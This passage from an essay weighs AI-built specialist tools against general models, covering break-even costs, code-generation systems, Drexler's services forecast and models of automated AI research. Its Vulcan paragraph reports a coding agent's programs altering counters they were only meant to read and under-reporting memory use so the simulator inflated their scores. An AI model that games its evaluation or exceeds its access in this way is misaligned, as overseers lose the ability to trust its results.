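Such a tool can still fall behind a newer one. In SimpleEvol, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-mini both wrote rules for choosing the next city on a travelling-salesman route. GPT-4.1-nano's rule weighs the distance to the next city against a rough estimate of the rest of the trip. GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, wrote a rule that also builds a network of short links between the remaining cities and calculates how much postponing each city would lengthen the route. Its training routes were about 3% shorter on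 average (5.97 against 6.15). This is good evidence for the compiled-output reading's claim that better builders write better tools. Because the better rule is also a specialist program, the result gives no sign that specialist tools as a class are becoming obsolete.

An AI-built specialist has also led at least one public ranking. AutoFyn built and improved an agent for data tasks without human intervention, and that agent was first on the Spider 2.0 dbt leaderboard on July 31, 2026. The entries use different models, so the ranking can't show how much of the lead comes from the agent's design. The result is also too recent to show whether the lead will last.

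### Narrow systems that learned their content

Some specialist tools have lasted much longer, including those for predicting protein structure and weather. Chess engines have always been ahead of general models.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned mainly from the large public archive of structures measured in laboratories. Its designers also built in a lot of knowledge, such as a way of handling positions that gives equivalent results however the protein is turned. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped that special treatment of rotation and relied less on comparing related proteins. It was still a specialist system but had less built-in knowledge, so the bitter lesson applied within a specialist system.

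Weather forecasting changed in a similar way. Traditional forecasts solve physics equations on a grid. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, learned from 39 years of weather data and in 2023 beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. The European weather centre ECMWF began regular forecasts with its own learned model in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The learned systems still depend partly on physics, because both their training data and the description of current weather that they start from come from combining observations with a physics model.

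Through 2025, no general language model had taken over either job. GraphCast's description of the weather at a single moment contains more than 200 million numbers, and a language model that had to write them out one by one would finish too late for the forecast to be useful. A general model is more likely to displace a specialist tool by building a better one. In the 2026 *ReproBAIT* tests, coding agents could match or beat some published biology tools by building narrow tools of their own.

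These cases are evidence that narrow systems can last, but only weak evidence of a return to knowledge engineering. AlphaFold and GraphCast are narrow because each does one job, but they got most of their content from data. In knowledge engineering, people supply the content. A system can be narrow without being built that way, so not every successful specialist counts against the bitter lesson.

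Some systems of each kind have lasted and others have failed. AlphaProof gained most of its ability through learning, yet it lost its lead at olympiads within a year. By contrast, the travelling salesman experiments in SimpleEvol used reference routes from solvers based on the Lin–Kernighan method, which people developed in the 1970s. SimpleEvol's best rules with GPT-5-mini produced routes that were longer than the reference routes by 4.8% for 50 cities and 9.5% for 200. Having to pick one city at a time severely handicapped those rules, but new methods are still measured against a hand-designed one.

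### What makes a specialist last

A fixed task, such as chess, helps a specialist system last, because a finished program doesn't adapt when its task changes. A software team's work does change, which is one reason its workflows go out of date so quickly. But a fixed task is not enough, since specialists for the IOI lasted five months and those for the IMO a year, even though the form of both contests hardly changed.

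A strict evaluator lets builders refine a specialist until it is very good and trust the result, but it also gives a lab a clear reward for training the next general model. Programming contests have excellent evaluators, and o3 learned to do without the hand-designed strategy through reinforcement learning on scores of this kind. A specialist may therefore lose its lead sooner if its task has a strict evaluator and nothing else protects that lead.

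Tight speed limits protect specialist tools better. IOI contestants have ten hours for six problems, so a model has time to think, write programs and test them. But a chess engine must judge thousands or millions of positions per second, and a flow controller must adjust its jets before a model could write out a paragraph of reasoning. Faster chips alone won't remove the specialist's advantage, because a small program runs faster on them too. Cost can protect a tool in much the same way.

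Data can keep a specialist tool ahead of a general model for a long time, but only while the general model lacks that data. Protein structures and weather records are largely public, so a lab could train a general model on them if it thought the effort worthwhile. But a factory's sensor records may keep a small model ahead for as long as the owner keeps them private, whether engineers wrote the model's rules or an algorithm learned them.

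## When a specialist system is cheaper than asking the general model

People may choose a specialist system even when a general model does the job better, because every answer from the general model costs money. A specialist system costs money to build but often almost nothing to run, so whether it is worth building depends mainly on how many times people will use it.

### The break-even number of uses

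Let $B$ be the cost of building the tool, $g$ the cost of asking the general model once, and $s$ the cost of using the tool once. After $N$ uses, the general model has cost $Ng$ and the tool has cost $B + Ns$. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{B}{g - s}.$$

The tool becomes cheaper than asking the model after $N^*$ uses. If $s$ is as large as $g$, the tool never pays for itself. The formula assumes that the tool and the model do the job equally well.

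Suppose a tool costs \$100 to build and \$0.00001 per use, and the general model costs one cent per use. The tool breaks even after about 10,000 uses. A shop that handles 30 refund requests a day would take 11 months to reach that point, while a large payment processor would pass it within minutes.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower break-even point, measured in tokens instead of dollars. A model used 9,600 tokens to write a short function for a business workflow, and the function then ran without the model. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the function broke even after about 17 transactions. This count leaves out the work of the people who wrote the specifications and the tested templates that the model's code had to fit into.

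The number of runs needed to break even varies enormously. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) describes earlier research that applied the same formula to the energy a model uses to speed up an existing program. One set-up cut the energy per run by 49% but needed 220,324 runs to save as much energy as the optimisation had used. Some very inefficient programs broke even within 100 runs.

### When the price of general AI falls

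In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of general AI falls 13-fold a year. They measured the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about \$0.30 per question in January 2025 to \$0.0004 in less than 18 months. Because the estimate holds performance fixed, the newest model may still cost as much as the one before it. The estimate also leaves out people's time, such as time spent checking the answers.

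If the builder is a general model, a falling price makes the tool cheaper to build as well as making the model cheaper to ask. After $t$ years of 13-fold falls, with $s$ unchanged,

$$N^*(t) = \frac{B/13^t}{g/13^t - s} = \frac{B}{g - 13^t s}.$$

The falls in $B$ and $g$ cancel out, so at first the break-even point barely moves:

| Years from now | Cost to build | Model's cost per use | Break-even uses | Saving on a million uses |
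|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100 | \$0.01 | 10,000 | \$9,890 |
| 1 | \$7.69 | \$0.00077 | 10,100 | \$752 |
| 2 | \$0.59 | \$0.000059 | 12,000 | \$49 |
| 3 | \$0.05 | \$0.0000046 | never | none |

After about 2.7 years, $g$ drops below $s$ and the tool stops paying for itself. That date depends heavily on how fast the general model's price falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of only 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and at 5-fold the general model would take 4.3 years to become cheaper than the tool.

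The tool's running cost, $s$, should fall too. Roodman and Bye say AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than compute. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If $s$ falls at that rate, the crossing comes after 3.2 years instead of 2.7.

It may never come, though. Even a small language model with a billion active parameters does about two billion arithmetic operations per token, and a short program may need only a few hundred for the whole job. Most of the \$0.00001 in the example would probably pay for things like servers and record-keeping, which the general model needs as well. Those costs are in both $g$ and $s$, so they cancel in the difference. The general model is therefore unlikely to become cheaper to run than a short program. The bigger change is in the last column of the table, where two years of falling prices reduce the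 saving on a million uses from almost \$10,000 to \$49, so hardly anyone would bother to commission the tool.

$B$ and $g$ can also fall at different rates. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Building the specialist system may require a recent model, whose price is still falling quickly, while an older model, whose price is falling more slowly, could do the job itself. If $B$ fell 75-fold over the next year and $g$ only 4.7-fold, the break-even point would drop from 10,000 uses to about 630.

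Human labour raises the break-even point. Suppose half of the \$100 pays someone to write the evaluator, and this person's wages don't fall. The break-even point rises from 10,000 uses to about 71,000 after one year and about a million after two. A tool that AI builds without help can stay worthwhile for years on a modest number of uses, but if building it takes even an hour of an expert's time, it soon needs a huge number of uses to recover its cost.

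### Maintenance and mistakes

Most tools need some upkeep. If a tool costs $m$ per month to maintain and people use it $n$ times a month, the number of months before it pays for itself is

$$T = \frac{B}{n(g - s) - m}.$$

If maintenance costs \$20 a month, the tool in the example needs about 2,000 uses a month to cover it. At 5,000 uses a month, the tool pays for itself in 3.3 months, after about 16,700 uses. Some of the workflows that new models overtook within months would not have lasted that long.

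A tool also meets cases it can't handle. Suppose it recognises a share $f$ of them and passes them to the general model, and makes an extra, unnoticed mistake in a share $e$ of all cases, each costing $L$. Then

$$N^* = \frac{B}{(1-f)g - s - eL}.$$

If the tool hands 20% of cases to the general model and makes no extra mistakes, the break-even point rises only to about 12,500 uses. Unnoticed mistakes raise it much more. One extra mistake per 1,000 cases, at \$5 each, brings it to about 33,400, and with two per 1,000 the tool never breaks even. As AI gets cheaper, the tool saves less per case but each mistake still costs \$5, so even the tool with one extra mistake per 1,000 would stop being worthwhile within a year.

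A tool can fail badly outside its range. Trooskens and colleagues tried to extract information from 5,680 scanned invoices, which came from hundreds of vendors and often contained badly recognised text. A program that only matched fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, against 80.0% for a language model. It did worst on amounts of money (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%). A mixed system, in which fixed code ran the workflow and called the model to read the fields, also reached 80.0%, with less than half the typical delay. A better program might have narrowed the gap, but invoices vary in ways that are hard to list in advance.

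Reliability can also favour the tool. On workflows that needed no interpretation of messy text, the compiled functions always gave the same output for the same input, while the model did so 95% of the time, even at its least random setting. The functions typically took 4.5 milliseconds to respond, and the model about two seconds. A faulty function will repeat its mistakes, but this makes them easier to reproduce, and tests against known answers caught all 16 faulty functions out of 400 before anyone would have used them. For a hospital or an insurer that must explain its decisions, this reliability may matter more than the saving on tokens.

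### How much of the task is procedure

Small models sometimes fail because they choose the wrong next step. A small model may be able to read a phone's settings and interpret a customer's complaint, yet try the repairs in the wrong order or stop too soon. A builder can fix this by writing a procedure once, but tasks that require judgement need it afresh in every case.

Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from procedure. They had a large model, Kimi-K3, solve practice tasks, and kept 539 records of successful attempts. Claude 5 Opus used the steps that recurred in these records to write 37 small operations, such as checking whether a policy allows a change. Each operation calls Granite-4.2-8B, a small model with fixed weights, and automatically checks its output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted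 125 rules from the same records.

A search then combined the operations and rules, starting from a simple program that people had written. It looked for the program $P$ with the lowest

$$f(P) = |P| + 100\,d(P),$$

where $|P|$ is the number of rules in use and $d(P)$ measures how far the program's actions depart from the required ones on training tasks. The search therefore preferred the shorter of two programs that did equally well. The finished program either writes the reasoning that a second model, the "student", follows, or checks the actions that the student proposes.

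The results depended on the task:

| Test | Granite-4.2-8B alone | Granite-4.2-8B with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom (repairing phone service) | 43.0% | 91.2% |
| Retail (orders and returns) | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| LiveMCPBench (finding the right tool) | 28.4% | 42.1% |

On Telecom, three larger students reached 93.3% to 94.4% with the same program, and no other method got any student above 57.9%. The program looks up the customer, works through the diagnostic steps in order, reads each setting before changing it, skips repairs that are already in place, and tests the service again. Once the program supplied that order, the choice of student hardly mattered. On LiveMCPBench, the student still had to choose among many tools, and the larger students stayed 3 to 13 points ahead.

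Retail conversations are much shorter than Telecom ones, at about 9 turns against 40, and the models already did fairly well on them, so a procedure had less to correct. One of the larger students got the best Retail score, 86.0%, after ordinary training on the same records, but scored 79.8% with the program. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

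Bhat and colleagues also tested where the Telecom procedure came from. One of the larger students scored 47.4% alone and 68.4% with the hand-written starting program. The score rose to 75.4% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved that program without seeing the records, and to 94.4% with the full method. People's knowledge of how to troubleshoot a phone accounts for 21 of the 47 points gained, which is good evidence for the return reading. The largest model's recorded solutions seem to account for most of the rest.

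The program did not save computation compared with running the same student alone. Bhat and colleagues report that it used 4.7 to 9.8 times as much per task for the three larger students. Their token counts give the same figures, assuming two operations per active parameter per token. For the student that needed the least computation, a run took about $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations alone and $2.9 \times 10^{15}$ with the program. But they left out the roughly 80% of Granite's input that came from a cache, while counting all of the students' input. Counting every input token would raise the range to about 8 to 27 times.

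Extra computation alone doesn't explain the Telecom result. When Bhat and colleagues let Granite spend a similar number of tokens on planning and criticising the students' actions, without the program, the students did worse than when they worked alone. The program might save a company money by letting it use a small model instead of a large one, but Bhat and colleagues did not measure what Kimi-K3 would cost on the same tests. Here $s$ is the cost of more than 100 small-model calls per task, which is far more than the cost of running a short function.

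### Jobs too fast for a general model

Whatever its price, the general model is too slow for some jobs, such as congestion control, which decides how much data a computer may send before it waits for confirmation. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a test link that carried 12 million bits, or about 1,000 standard packets, a second. If a model took two seconds to answer, the link could carry about 2,000 packets in that time.

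Their system, PolicySmith, uses the language model only at build time. A person supplies an evaluator and a template for the missing function, and the model writes candidates, as in FunSearch. PolicySmith's main test was web caching, where a program must decide which stored item to delete when space runs out. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 scoring functions for each of eight records of real storage traffic. One of the best adds points for frequent use, subtracts points for age and size, and adjusts the score if the cache has deleted the item before. Every function PolicySmith selected matched or beat all 14 existing methods on the traffic it was built for. The eight searches cost about \$7 in model use.

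The functions were less dependable on other traffic. The best one beat every existing method on 64% of the records in its collection, and the worst on only 14%. Dwivedula and colleagues accept this because they want a new function for each workload. That would have been far too expensive when experts wrote every function, but it is reasonable at about a dollar each, as long as something detects when the workload has changed.

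The congestion-control experiment showed much less. Of 100 candidate programs, 63 passed the Linux kernel's safety checker on the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. The programs that passed used from 23% to 98% of the link's capacity. Dwivedula and colleagues tested only whether a model could write valid code for the kernel and did not claim to have improved on existing methods.

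The same group found more serious safety problems in a follow-up, *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). They had a coding agent write ten cache programs with full access to the surrounding code. Four programs altered counters they were only supposed to read, and one contained a memory error that the tests never triggered. In a separate search, the best program under-reported its memory use, so the simulator let it store too much, which inflated its results. Vulcan prevents many such faults by restricting the model to small functions in a language without pointers or endless loops. People still have to write the surrounding template, which took 62 to 104 lines in the examples.

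With these restrictions, Vulcan built a scheduler for cloud computing jobs that can run on cheap machines the provider may take back at any time. Building it cost \$11 in model use. Across 21,600 simulated jobs, it saved an average of \$2.81 more per job than the best scheduler from an unrestricted search, so it would recover the \$11 after about four jobs. Both schedulers are specialist systems, so the saving comes from better decisions, and cheaper general models alone would not reduce it.

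Caching was harder for Vulcan. Its functions for 32 combinations of traffic and cache settings cost \$272 to produce. They beat all nine existing methods on only two combinations and were in the top three on 13. A cache also has to run fast, and in the simulator Vulcan's functions took about 13 times as long as the simplest method, which deletes the oldest item. LRB, which uses machine learning, took 361 times as long as the simplest method. The need for speed therefore counts against learned systems as well as general models, and it can favour short rules even where a learned system makes better choices.

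Learning can still supply the settings for those rules. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) describes a cache that makes each decision with a simple, fast rule designed by people and uses a trained model only to tune the rule's settings to the traffic. On 1,035 records of real traffic, it avoided more misses on average than the leading methods and was as fast as ordinary rules.

There is still little public evidence that companies are using AI-written rules like these in production. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, compares several systems that use language models to improve how data centres schedule work. Most of their results had been tested in simulators, and only AlphaEvolve, whose scheduling formula Google uses, was reported to be in production. In May, Google DeepMind (2026) had said that AlphaEvolve also improved the rules by which Google's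 Spanner database reorganises stored data, cutting the extra writing this causes by 20%. Google's experience may not carry over to smaller companies, because Google can test a rule on its own traffic and recover the cost over an enormous number of uses.

### What the savings mean for the bitter lesson

Sutton compares methods by what they can achieve as computation grows. A company that replaces a model with a program usually wants the same result for less money, so the switch is little evidence of which method could achieve more. The game code in *AutoHarness*, for instance, would have been worth using for its savings even if it had played slightly worse than GPT-5.2-High. Widespread use of specialist systems is therefore compatible with the bitter lesson and doesn't show that knowledge engineering has returned.

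Specialist systems can remain worthwhile even as computation gets cheaper. In Sutton's examples, researchers used the extra computation to play better chess or recognise more words. Someone processing refunds has little use for improvement once the answers are right, and would rather save the money. For jobs like that, falling prices also make specialist systems cheaper to build, and the general model gains an advantage only when a specialist's remaining savings no longer justify the trouble of owning it.

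The cost argument doesn't settle whether explicit rules are better than learned weights when both get the same compute. Bhat and colleagues come closest to testing this. Both of their methods learned from the same records, and the search for the program used about $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations, while the training runs for each student used between $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{19}$. On Telecom the program beat training by more than 40 points for all three students, while on Retail it won for two and lost for one. However, the operation counts omit the frontier models that wrote the program's parts, and a few hundred examples are very little for training, whose strength is learning from large amounts of data. A stronger test would give both methods many times more practice tasks and measure whether the program's lead on Telecom shrinks.

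## Which reading forecasts should use

The choice between the two readings matters to a forecaster only where their predictions differ, and on many practical questions they agree. Suppose a manufacturer asks whether AI-written controllers will be better and cheaper in 2028 than they are now. Supporters of the return reading say yes because writing down knowledge has become cheap, and supporters of the compiled-output reading say yes because builders keep improving, so the manufacturer can plan without deciding which reading is right.

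### Predictions that can fail

| What happens | Return reading | Compiled-output reading | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation gets cheaper | People commission more specialist systems, and written rules keep their lead over trained networks | People commission more specialist systems, and builders fill them with whatever scores best, including networks | Only about what the systems contain |
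| A stronger general model arrives | It does best by extending the most developed existing program | It soon builds an equally good program from nothing | Yes |
| People put more engineering into one domain | The gains add up and survive the next model | The gains are real, but the next model wipes out most of them | Yes |
| No evaluator exists | Experts' rules still give useful systems, at a high cost in checking | Builders can't search, so their systems are little better than a first guess | Hardly, since both expect fewer and worse systems |

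A laboratory could test the prediction about stronger models whenever a new one comes out. In half of the runs, the model would get the best human-written program for a task. In the other half, it would get only the task and the evaluator, with the same budget. The compiled-output reading fails this test if the runs without the program are still well behind when the budget runs out, and the return reading fails if they catch up. The starting program has to be human-written, because a defender of the compiled-output reading could call an AI-written one compiled output and claim that either result supports the reading.

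The prediction about engineering effort already has some evidence. OpenAI's hand-designed strategy for the 2024 programming olympiad lost its value within five months, as the compiled-output reading predicts. The best human-written StarCraft bots still beat everything that models write in an hour, which fits the return reading for now. A forecast needs a deadline so that it can be proved wrong, and two years is reasonable where several new models arrive each year.

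Without an evaluator, the choice between the readings is mostly a matter of wording. Even PUFF's engineers needed sample cases to find the gaps in their rules. An AI builder in the same position could write plausible rules just as quickly, but someone would still have to check them.

### Drexler's forecast of specialised services

Eric Drexler made a similar forecast before language models could write useful programs. In 2019, many people who worked on AI risk expected a single agent that would rewrite itself until it far surpassed humans. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started instead from how people produce AI systems. He argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research and development. This research and development produces systems that each do a particular job, which he called services, and one of those services is developing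 new ones.

A collection of services that can produce any new service on request would be as flexible as a general intelligence, even though no single system in it would do everything. Drexler (2019) made this point in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January: "Automated service development is general intelligence".

This forecast separates development from use, much as a builder is separate from a specialist system. In Drexler's example, a translation service might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but it doesn't need the equipment that developed it. The developer can use far more computation than any one translation needs, and can test the finished product before anyone relies on it. The developer can also pool experience, as when a company trains all its self-driving cars on data from each car's driving. Drexler expected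 people to keep defining what the automated searches should look for, at least for some time.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that surpassed humans at nearly everything. But he doubted that the services could stay separate. Many tasks don't divide neatly, and he gave the example of writing his comments, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. He also argued that requiring people to understand how the parts fit together would put such a system at a disadvantage, because networks that learn a whole task at once were already beating designs that people had divided into stages. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar faculties, combining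 them would be more efficient. Finally, he expected companies to remove people who slowed the services down, until the services merged into one system that makes decisions.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a related idea, that AI could stay safe by only giving information while people take all the actions. Branwen's economic argument is that owners will want to remove people from their systems because people slow them down. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to decide, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. In chess tournaments where people could consult engines, human players went from choosing most of the moves to choosing among the engine's suggestions, and by about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

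Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything that a tool can. This argument covers what the systems can achieve but not the time and computing power they need. A general agent could decide which item to delete from a web cache, but the cache would fill up before it decided. Branwen is also arguing against a narrower position than Drexler's forecast, which allows some of the services to be agents.

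#### What has happened since

General models came first, and nobody assembled them from separate services. One model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, much as one would expect from Ngo's point about shared faculties. The AIs that build specialist systems are agents of the kind Branwen described, since they choose and run their own experiments and decide what to try next.

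Drexler was right that AI would automate much of AI development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report figures from Anthropic on this. AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. With only high-level supervision, they completed 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August 2026.

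Drexler was also right about many of the products. Google's scheduling formula and the flow controllers are services in his sense, because each does one job and can't develop anything. By 2025, he was describing an AI ecosystem in *AI Prospects* where "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

General agents provided the ability to build AI systems, and many of the systems they build are narrow. Forecasters who asked only whether the future belonged to services or to agents combined the question of where the ability comes from, which depends on training general models, with the question of where the work gets done, which depends more on speed and cost.

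### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

If AI research becomes fully automated, general models might improve so quickly that any forecast about specialist systems would be out of date within months. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this won't happen, because improvement in most fields depends on contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument has four premises:

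1. A system can't become good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. More efficient learning can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't supply it either.

Reed concludes that the data will come mainly from using AI throughout the economy, so automated research will not quickly produce superintelligence in every domain.

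Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how companies improve their models. Mechanize, a firm that sells training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure. If practice in one area reliably improved all the others, companies would hardly need to work this way.

The second premise depends on the difference between a record of doing something and a description of it. Source code is the finished work, which helps explain why models learned to program so early. Most of what is online about the card game Dominion is advice, and Reed finds that Claude writes well about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

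Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. The first is that automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches a skill without access to the real thing. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one standard test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some facts don't exist until people act. For example, what customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet, so a simulator can't provide the answer.

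#### The best reply

The strongest reply is that a system could learn quickly after it starts work. People often become useful within weeks at jobs they have never done before. A model that learned from experience as efficiently as a person, and kept learning while people used it, would still need contact with the world but might not need much. Its copies could also share what they learned, which new employees can't do nearly as well.

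Reed replies that a laboratory needs a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method is better, and that automated researchers confined to a data centre wouldn't have one. But a laboratory can hold back whole games or programming languages and measure how fast each method learns them. ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar games, already works roughly this way. It is still unclear whether a method that learns new games quickly would also learn to negotiate a contract quickly.

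One reader of Reed's essay suggested that broad skill could arrive suddenly, as in grokking, where a network sometimes begins to generalise after a long period of training with little sign of it. In that case, years of correcting failures one at a time would be a poor guide to what comes next. Nobody knows where such a threshold might lie, so this possibility is more a reason to widen a forecast's error bars than to move its date earlier.

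The reply weakens the third premise a good deal but doesn't remove the delay, because a drug trial takes months however fast researchers learn from it. Chan and colleagues also expect data to limit some domains much more than others. AI agents can change a training program and see the result quickly, but biology may depend on slower and costlier experiments.

If Reed is right, missing data protects existing specialist systems from general models, but it also leaves builders without an evaluator, so they can't make good new specialists for the same job. That gives the advantage to whoever already does the work and can measure the results. A forecaster who accepts this argument should make a separate forecast for each domain.

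### How forecasts use labour and computation

Forecasts of automated AI research usually model progress as depending on research labour, whether human or AI, and computation for experiments. Forethought, a research organisation, has simulated progress after full automation, holding computation constant and letting AI labour grow in proportion to software quality. The result depends heavily on how easily extra labour can substitute for computation.

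Economists often describe this with a formula for total research effort $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $K$ is computation for research, $L$ is labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computation. The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computation to labour by about $\sigma$%. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation. If it is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, and adding labour without more computation can raise research output only up to a limit.

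If both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, $F$ also starts at 1. If $L$ then grows without limit while $K$ stays fixed, $F$ approaches $0.5^{1/\rho}$. With $\rho = -0.2$, that limit is 32, close to the roughly 30-fold maximum speed-up in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* With $\rho = -1$, it is only 2. These values of $\rho$ correspond to elasticities $\sigma$ of 0.83 and 0.5, so a modest disagreement about $\sigma$ can change the maximum speed-up from 32-fold to 2-fold.

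#### Estimates of how replaceable computation is

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how strongly the companies increased computation per employee as computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and found an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, AI labour could replace computation fairly easily.

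Larger models may need larger experiments, so what matters might be how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. They then revised the estimate to reflect this, and it fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

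Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define the categories differently. Either way, people outside the companies know too little to choose between an elasticity of 2.58 and one near zero.

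Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say that, based on limited data, an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate more.

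#### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experiments and asks whether AI can replace human researchers. In this setting, sustained acceleration requires improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does with each unit of computation. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is limited by the people who do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of computation has to cover more and more tasks.

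Each kind of progress must keep up with the growth in research effort. With growth measured on a logarithmic scale, the two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1.$$

The efficiency condition compares growth in efficiency ($g_\nu$) with growth in research effort ($g_R$). For the capability condition, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In the formula, $g_h$ is the horizon's growth rate, $s$ is the share of that growth due to better software, and $k$ converts longer horizons into a larger share of automated work. The parameter $\sigma$ describes how easily some research tasks can replace others.

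Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both are above 1, but efficiency is only just above it. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, so measuring it better would help more than improving any other measurement in the model.

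Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a more cautious result. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising.

They also allow for something close to Reed's conclusion. AI could rapidly get better at the narrow skills that improve AI while its skills in the wider economy improve slowly. Even within AI research, it may speed up some parts much more than others. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, eliminating the computation for one would only double the efficiency of the whole. The gains from some specialist tools for AI development are limited in the same way. For example,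 code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

### If computation stops getting cheaper

Sutton's economic claim depends on computation getting cheaper, so a long stall would favour the return reading. The effect would probably be gradual, because two different things could stall.

If the price of computation stopped falling but software kept improving, general AI would still get cheaper. Assuming the contributions of hardware and software multiply, the annual fall in cost in the earlier example would slow from 13-fold to about 8.5-fold. After two years, the specialist tool in that example would save about \$130 on a million uses instead of \$49, which is still a very small saving.

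The builders would be affected more if total computation stopped growing, whether for lack of power or money. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computation. Without growth in computation, horizons would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The 46% is uncertain, and Tadepalli's range of 31% to 71% gives doubling times from 423 days down to 185. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computation, so the slowdown could be worse than this calculation suggests.

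A stall would therefore give people more time to profit from engineering in one domain before a new model caught up. It would not necessarily bring back knowledge engineering by hand, because existing builders could still write the rules. Both readings predict that companies would have a stronger reason to spend scarce computation on tools that need little of it to run.

### Forecasting ability and use separately

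A third option is to make two separate forecasts without first choosing a reading. The first uses general trends, such as time horizons and the price of a given level of performance, to predict what builders will be able to make. The second predicts how much work will move to specialist systems, based on how often people do each job, what the alternatives cost, and whether anyone can score the results.

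For each job $j$ that passes the break-even test, let $N_j$ be the number of uses a year, $e_j$ the chance that a good evaluator exists by the forecast date, and $b_j$ the chance that a builder then succeeds. Jobs that fail the test have $b_j = 0$. The expected share of uses that moves to specialist systems is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, e_j\, b_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

Consider an invented company with three jobs, all of them frequent enough to break even:

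| Job | Uses a year | General model's cost per use | Chance of an evaluator | Chance the builder then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting payments | 900,000 | \$0.01 | 100% | 90% |
| Reading invoices | 90,000 | \$0.05 | 60% | 50% |
| Answering legal questions | 10,000 | \$2.00 | 10% | 50% |

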